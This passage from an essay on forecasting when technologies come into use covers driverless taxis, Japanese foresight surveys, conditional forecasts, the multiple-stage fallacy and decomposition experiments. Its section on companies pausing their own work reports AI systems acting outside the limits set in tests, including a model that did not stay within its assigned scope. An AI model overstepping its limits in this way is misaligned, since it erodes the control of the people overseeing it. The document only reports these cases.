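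Waymo's own study of 127 million miles, up to September 2025, found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The cars still have trouble on roads that engineers expected to be easy. The Verge reported in November 2026 that Waymo had taken its cars off highways again. Whether the expert panel's 20% forecast for driverless trips in 2030 comes true depends on such technical problems as well as on city councils' decisions.

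### Companies that stopped themselves

In 2026 the leading AI companies paused their own work several times after their systems acted outside the limits set for them in tests and training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training for its latest models and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in late September OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its assigned scope in internal tests.

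No law required these pauses, and customers had not refused the products. The pauses are a fourth way to slow a technology, alongside regulation, public opposition and consumer preference, although the companies may also have been thinking about lawsuits and future regulation. None of the forecasts compared in the previous section gave a probability that a company would halt its own training. *AI 2027* comes closest, but in its scenario a committee that includes government officials makes the decision.

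The companies' published policies would not have helped a forecaster much either. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. A forecaster would then have expected fewer pauses, but the company paused some of its training six months later.

So far the pauses look short compared with the trends they interrupted. A complete two-week halt delays a milestone by about two weeks, and these halts covered only part of the work. Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts in November, after all of these pauses. Their forecasts are conditional on no substantial slowdown, but they do not specify how long a pause would have to be to count as one, so forecasters and critics could later disagree about whether the condition had held. Shelving a release directly affects a deployment forecast, because customers cannot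 use a model that its developer withholds, however advanced it is.

### Scoring the forecasts in both directions

A few forecasts about laws, opposition and use now have outcomes.

| Forecast | Outcome | Restraint expected |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's forecasters: AI matters much more to the public by the end of 2025 | They were too high | Probably too much |
| *AI 2027*: a large protest in late 2026 changes almost nothing | Towns stop projects and voters pass more than 30 restrictions | Too little |
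| EU timetable: high-risk duties apply from August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 or later | Too much |
| Hinojosa: Texas lifts its permit pause on 4 November 2026 | Permits resume by 16 November | About right |
| Investors before the 2026 elections | AI infrastructure shares fall after the vote | Too little |
| Musk: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in public service | Too little, but the error was mostly technical |

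The forecasts erred in both directions. None gave a probability for the event, so we cannot judge their calibration, and they are too few and too varied to estimate how often such forecasts are wrong. The error in the first row may also have been a matter of timing, since a forecast of high public attention was wrong for 2025 but would have looked much better in November 2026. The opposition that mattered in 2026 came from zoning meetings rather than a Washington protest like the one *AI 2027* described. It was largely about electricity and water, and its organisers could win one town at a time.

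Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, and people sometimes cite this as evidence of overcorrection. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. But AI can solve olympiad problems without regulatory approval or customer demand, so these forecasts were wrong about feasibility.

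A forecaster can make that error even while underestimating social resistance. Suppose she expects that by some year AI will be able to do 50% of office tasks and firms will use it for 40% of those, so she forecasts that AI will do 20% of the work. When the year comes, AI can do 80% of the tasks, but rules and reluctance limit its use to 25% of those, so it does 20% of the work. Her forecast of use was exactly right, but her forecast of capability was much too low and she expected too little resistance.

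Low benchmark forecasts would be evidence of overcorrection only if forecasters lowered them because they expected laws or pauses to slow development. Their written reasons could show this, as could their forecasts of the same benchmark score with and without a limit on training.

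## Methods for including social forces in a forecast

A forecaster can account for law, opposition and demand by predicting when a technology will be in use separately from when it will work, by making a different forecast for each possible law, or by starting from what happened to similar technologies. A forecaster can also assign a probability to each step between a working machine and widespread use. Hardly anyone has tested whether these methods make deployment forecasts more accurate.

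### A second date for use

For most topics, Japan's ninth Delphi survey, in 2009–10, asked experts what year the technology would work somewhere in the world and what year people in Japan would be able to buy it or would use it widely. For solar power stations in space that beam electricity to the ground, the experts gave 2027 and 2037. NISTEP also lists a 12-year gap for burying the most radioactive waste (2022 to 2034), which needs a willing host town, but a five-year gap for recovering rare metals from old electronics (2015 to 2020).

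These gaps measure more than social resistance, because the two dates refer to different places. If an American firm builds the first orbiting power station and Japan takes ten years to afford one, there is a ten-year gap even if no regulator or protester caused any delay.

The gaps in the 2019 survey are much shorter. Of 15 topics printed in *2040年の未来予測*, published by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), 14 have gaps of two to four years. The science for 3D printing as productive as ordinary mass production is forecast for 2027 and its use for 2030. For drones that carry passengers in cities, the dates are 2029 and 2033. For predicting large inland earthquakes, the order is reversed, with use in 2036 and the science in 2037. According to a note, the nature of the survey makes such reversals possible. Each date summarises many people's answers to a separate question, so the gap between two dates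 may not match the delay that any respondent expected.

Experts seem to add only a little time for controversial technologies. 小林 (2021), in *ELSIの観点から見た第11回科学技術予測調査結果の特徴*, lists the ten topics from the same survey for which respondents most often wanted action on ethical, legal and social issues. The expected gap between a technology working and being in use averages 3.6 years for these topics, against 2.5 for the ministry's 15. One of the ten is a car that can drive itself anywhere, expected to work in 2030 and to be in use in 2034. For this car, 37% of respondents wanted action on such issues to make it work, and 63% wanted it to bring the car into use. On average, only about 14% of respondents on these ten topics were working on them at the time.

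Nobody appears to have compared the expected gaps with real ones. The reviews that found about 70% of old topics at least partly realised cover only surveys up to the seventh, and they did not measure how long it took for a technology to come into use after it became possible. A later check will also have trouble separating causes. In 2010 the experts expected a system that would let 80% of Japanese office work be done remotely to be possible in 2017 and in use by 2024. Because the pandemic sent office workers home in 2020, even a correct forecast of 2024 would be weak evidence of how long people normally take to accept such a system.

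The dates for use are also less stable. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared experts' answers when the tenth survey put the same questions to them twice. The median moved for about a fifth of the topics, usually to a date two or three years later, and it moved most often for use in society and for distant dates. Asking experts a second time can therefore shift a date by as much as the gap in the 2019 survey.

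### Conditional forecasts and reference classes

A forecaster who is unsure whether a law will pass can make one forecast with it and one without, as the Pentagon's task force did for supersonic airliners in 1965. If she also estimates the law's probability, she can combine the two into a single deployment forecast. Suppose she expects a city to have 1,000 driverless taxis if the council leaves the fleet uncapped and 200 if it sets a cap, and she thinks a cap is 25% likely. Her overall forecast is 0.75 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 200, or 800 taxis. If the council then votes for a cap, readers can use her forecast of 200 instead.

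The difference of 800 taxis between the two forecasts can't be attributed to the cap alone, because councils are more likely to cap a fleet after a bad crash, and the crash would frighten off some passengers whatever the council did. The forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the two futures happens and the forecast for the other is never tested.

The forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, built a set of AI forecasts around four scenarios for 2030. Only five or six people forecast each question on average, and the organisers say the results have low to moderate resilience, meaning that new information could easily change them.

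A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to give a starting probability. The data centres already planned in Pennsylvania are a good reference class for a new one there. Opposition halted or delayed more than a quarter of them, so a forecaster could start with about a 25% chance of the same happening to the new project and adjust for the site. Whole technologies are harder to classify. Driverless taxis need permits, as nuclear plants do, and have willing customers, as IVF does, but those two cases would lead to opposite forecasts. No study seems to have tested whether reference classes improve forecasts of regulation or opposition, though using them at least requires forecasters to say which past cases they are relying on.

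### Conditional trees

Conditional trees are a way to identify events worth forecasting separately. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 specialists in AI and catastrophic risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The main question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewees named events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change their answer. Some of these events mattered only if an earlier one had happened, and these dependencies form the tree's branches.

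The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with definite rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if the event did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the value of information, which reflects how far a person expects the answer to move their belief.

This measure gives higher scores to events that are both influential and reasonably likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a product a 42% chance of wide use. A total ban would cut that to 2%, but she thinks a ban is only 5% likely. She thinks a rule requiring human supervision is 50% likely, and the chance of wide use would be 30% with the rule and 54% without it. On average, learning whether the ban will happen would move her forecast by 4 percentage points and learning whether the supervision rule will happen would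 move it by 12, so the supervision rule is three times as useful to watch.

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). For questions settled between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant. One of the more informative questions was about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and that revenue depends partly on demand. The question scored 1.68% of the maximum, while a platform question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%. A tree built for a question about AI use rather than extinction could easily reverse the ranking of these two questions.

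The trial measured how much eight people expected to change their minds, which they may have misjudged. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check whether forecasters' beliefs move as they predicted, starting in 2030 as the first questions are settled. On Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can forecast extinction with and without each of four of the events. In a related project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to look for near-term questions that would most change their views on the risk of an AI catastrophe, which some put at 20% and others at 0.12%. Neither project tested whether forecasts became more accurate, and no one appears to have published a tree for a deployment forecast.

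### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that AI will read half of a country's X-rays without a doctor by 2035. She judges each stage separately, giving a probability of 0.8 that the system works well enough, 0.7 that the law permits it and 0.75 that hospitals adopt it. She then multiplies these to get 0.42. Someone who used 0.8 as the forecast would be treating legal permission and adoption as certain.

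Now a colleague points out that insurers must cover the system, it must connect to hospital records, and hospitals must have the money to buy it. If each of these also has a probability of 0.8, the forecast falls by nearly half, to about 0.22, even though nothing in the world has changed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, argues that forecasters can underestimate an outcome's probability when they split it into stages and multiply the stages' probabilities. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and gives three reasons for it, which the programmer Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). First, each probability should assume that every earlier stage has succeeded, but people who try to imagine this still don't raise their later estimates enough. Second, forecasters treat stages as necessary when the outcome could happen without them. Third,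 people prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make an outcome look almost impossible, which tempts sceptics to list more.

Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him about a 2% chance, roughly the result of six stages at even odds. Trump won the nomination. A technology can also spread without legal permission, as GM soya did in Brazil when farmers grew smuggled seed.

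Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that someone frozen after death would later be scanned and revived as a computer simulation. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, though he conceded that an early version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure. He thinks listing stages helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long and difficult a project will be. He says the method does much better than a single guess when businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something. But those businesses can count how many people pass each step, and forecasters of new legislation usually have no such data. Kaufman also asked for more examples, since two supposed failures do not show whether the method usually helps.

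Leaving out a required stage biases a forecast upwards, and people make this error unprompted. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that people often judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, which is impossible. For some pairs of events, at least 80% of judgements contain this error, though for others it is rare. *Burdensome Details*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, warns against this bias. A commenter on the essay partly excuses the error because an added detail can alert forecasters to a likely route they had not thought of.

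Listing ways to fail can mislead as much as listing requirements. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite case, in which a long list of alternative routes makes an event look likely. An opponent of the X-ray system could name five independent ways to block it, give each a 20% chance, and conclude that there is a 67% chance that at least one will succeed. A supporter could do the same calculation by treating the five obstacles as stages, each with an 80% chance of going well, and conclude that the system has a 33% chance of success.

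A consistency check catches some of the double counting. Suppose hospitals cannot adopt the system without insurance, money and a link to their records. If each of these new stages has a 0.8 chance and they are independent, the chance of having all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, which contradicts the forecaster's 0.75 chance that hospitals adopt the system. Either her 0.75 was too high, the new stages are more likely than 0.8, or hospitals can manage without one of them. She has to decide which before she multiplies the probabilities in her forecast.

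Publishing the stages also helps critics, who can substitute their own probabilities and see what forecast results. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests doing this because correcting a flawed model is easier than building a new one.

### When the stages share a cause

The answer of 0.42 treats permission and adoption as unrelated, but the same public mood can affect both. Suppose the country is equally likely to have a friendly or a hostile political climate in 2035. In the friendly one, permission has a probability of 0.95 and adoption 0.9. In the hostile one, they have 0.45 and 0.6. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.75, but the chance of a widely used system is now

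0.8 × (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.45

If the legislature allows the system, the climate is probably friendly, so the chance of adoption rises from 0.75 to about 0.80. Yudkowsky says people fail to use this conditional figure. With only two linked stages, using 0.75 instead lowers the forecast by 3 percentage points. The error grows as stages are added, as the table shows for three more stages, each with a probability of 0.95 in the friendly climate and 0.65 in the hostile one.

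| Calculation | Chance of wide use |
|---|---|
| Three stages, unrelated | 0.42 |
| Three stages, shared climate | 0.45 |
| Three stages, adoption higher where permission is harder | 0.39 |
| Six stages, unrelated | 0.22 |
| Six stages, shared climate | 0.32 |

The third row swaps the two adoption figures. That could happen if approval reassures patients only when the regulator is strict, so forecasters should not assume that a link between stages always raises the answer.

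Instructions for AI forecasters can lead them to wrongly ignore such links. A prompt tested in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tells a language model to estimate the probability of each contributing event and combine them, "considering how probabilities compound". It does not tell the model to assume, when estimating each probability, that the earlier events have happened. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for splitting a question into parts that other forecasters can answer without knowing the original. Unless a part includes the condition "if the law permits it", those forecasters will return the 0.75 rather than the 0.80.

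### Experiments on breaking judgements into parts

Psychologists have tested decomposition, or estimating parts and combining them, mostly on quantities that people could look up. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reports an experiment with 280 people recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon. Some estimated each quantity directly, and others estimated components that the researchers then multiplied. The table shows the typical factor by which estimates were wrong for five of the ten quantities, where 1 is exact.

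| Quantity | Estimated directly | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or more, which people find hard to picture, and worsened them for three of the four smaller quantities. To estimate the number of Argentine immigrants, participants had to estimate the US population, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of about two. The researchers concluded that decomposition is worth using when the target is large and uncertain and people can judge the parts better than the whole. The method did little to reduce overconfidence. People who used it expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of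 the truth, but 9% were.

The errors in the components must also not all be in the same direction. Two components that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. The Atomic Energy Commission's forecast for 2000 had a much larger error of this kind because it overestimated both electricity demand and nuclear power's share of it. MacGregor's *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), a review of the method, also warns about correlated errors and advises forecasters to break up the same problem in several ways and reconcile the results.

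These experiments apply better to forecasts of gigawatts or taxi rides than to the X-ray example, because the main benefit MacGregor and Armstrong found was for huge numbers, and the X-ray example estimates a probability of 0.42. The closest test on probabilities is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996). In two experiments, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions either directly or by giving probabilities that depended on a related event, much like the two political climates. The answers built from conditional probabilities were more accurate, and they changed less when the students took the questionnaire again. But the questions had known answers, so the experiments did not test forecasts of future events such as a legislature's decisions.

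No published experiment appears to have asked some forecasters for a single probability of use and others for probabilities by stage, then compared their accuracy once the outcomes were known. If many questions resembled the X-ray example and the true chance were 0.42, about 27 independent questions, scored by squared error, would be enough to show that a forecast of 0.42 beats one of 0.8 by two standard errors. If the true chance were 0.45, showing that 0.45 beats 0.42 would take about 4,400 questions.
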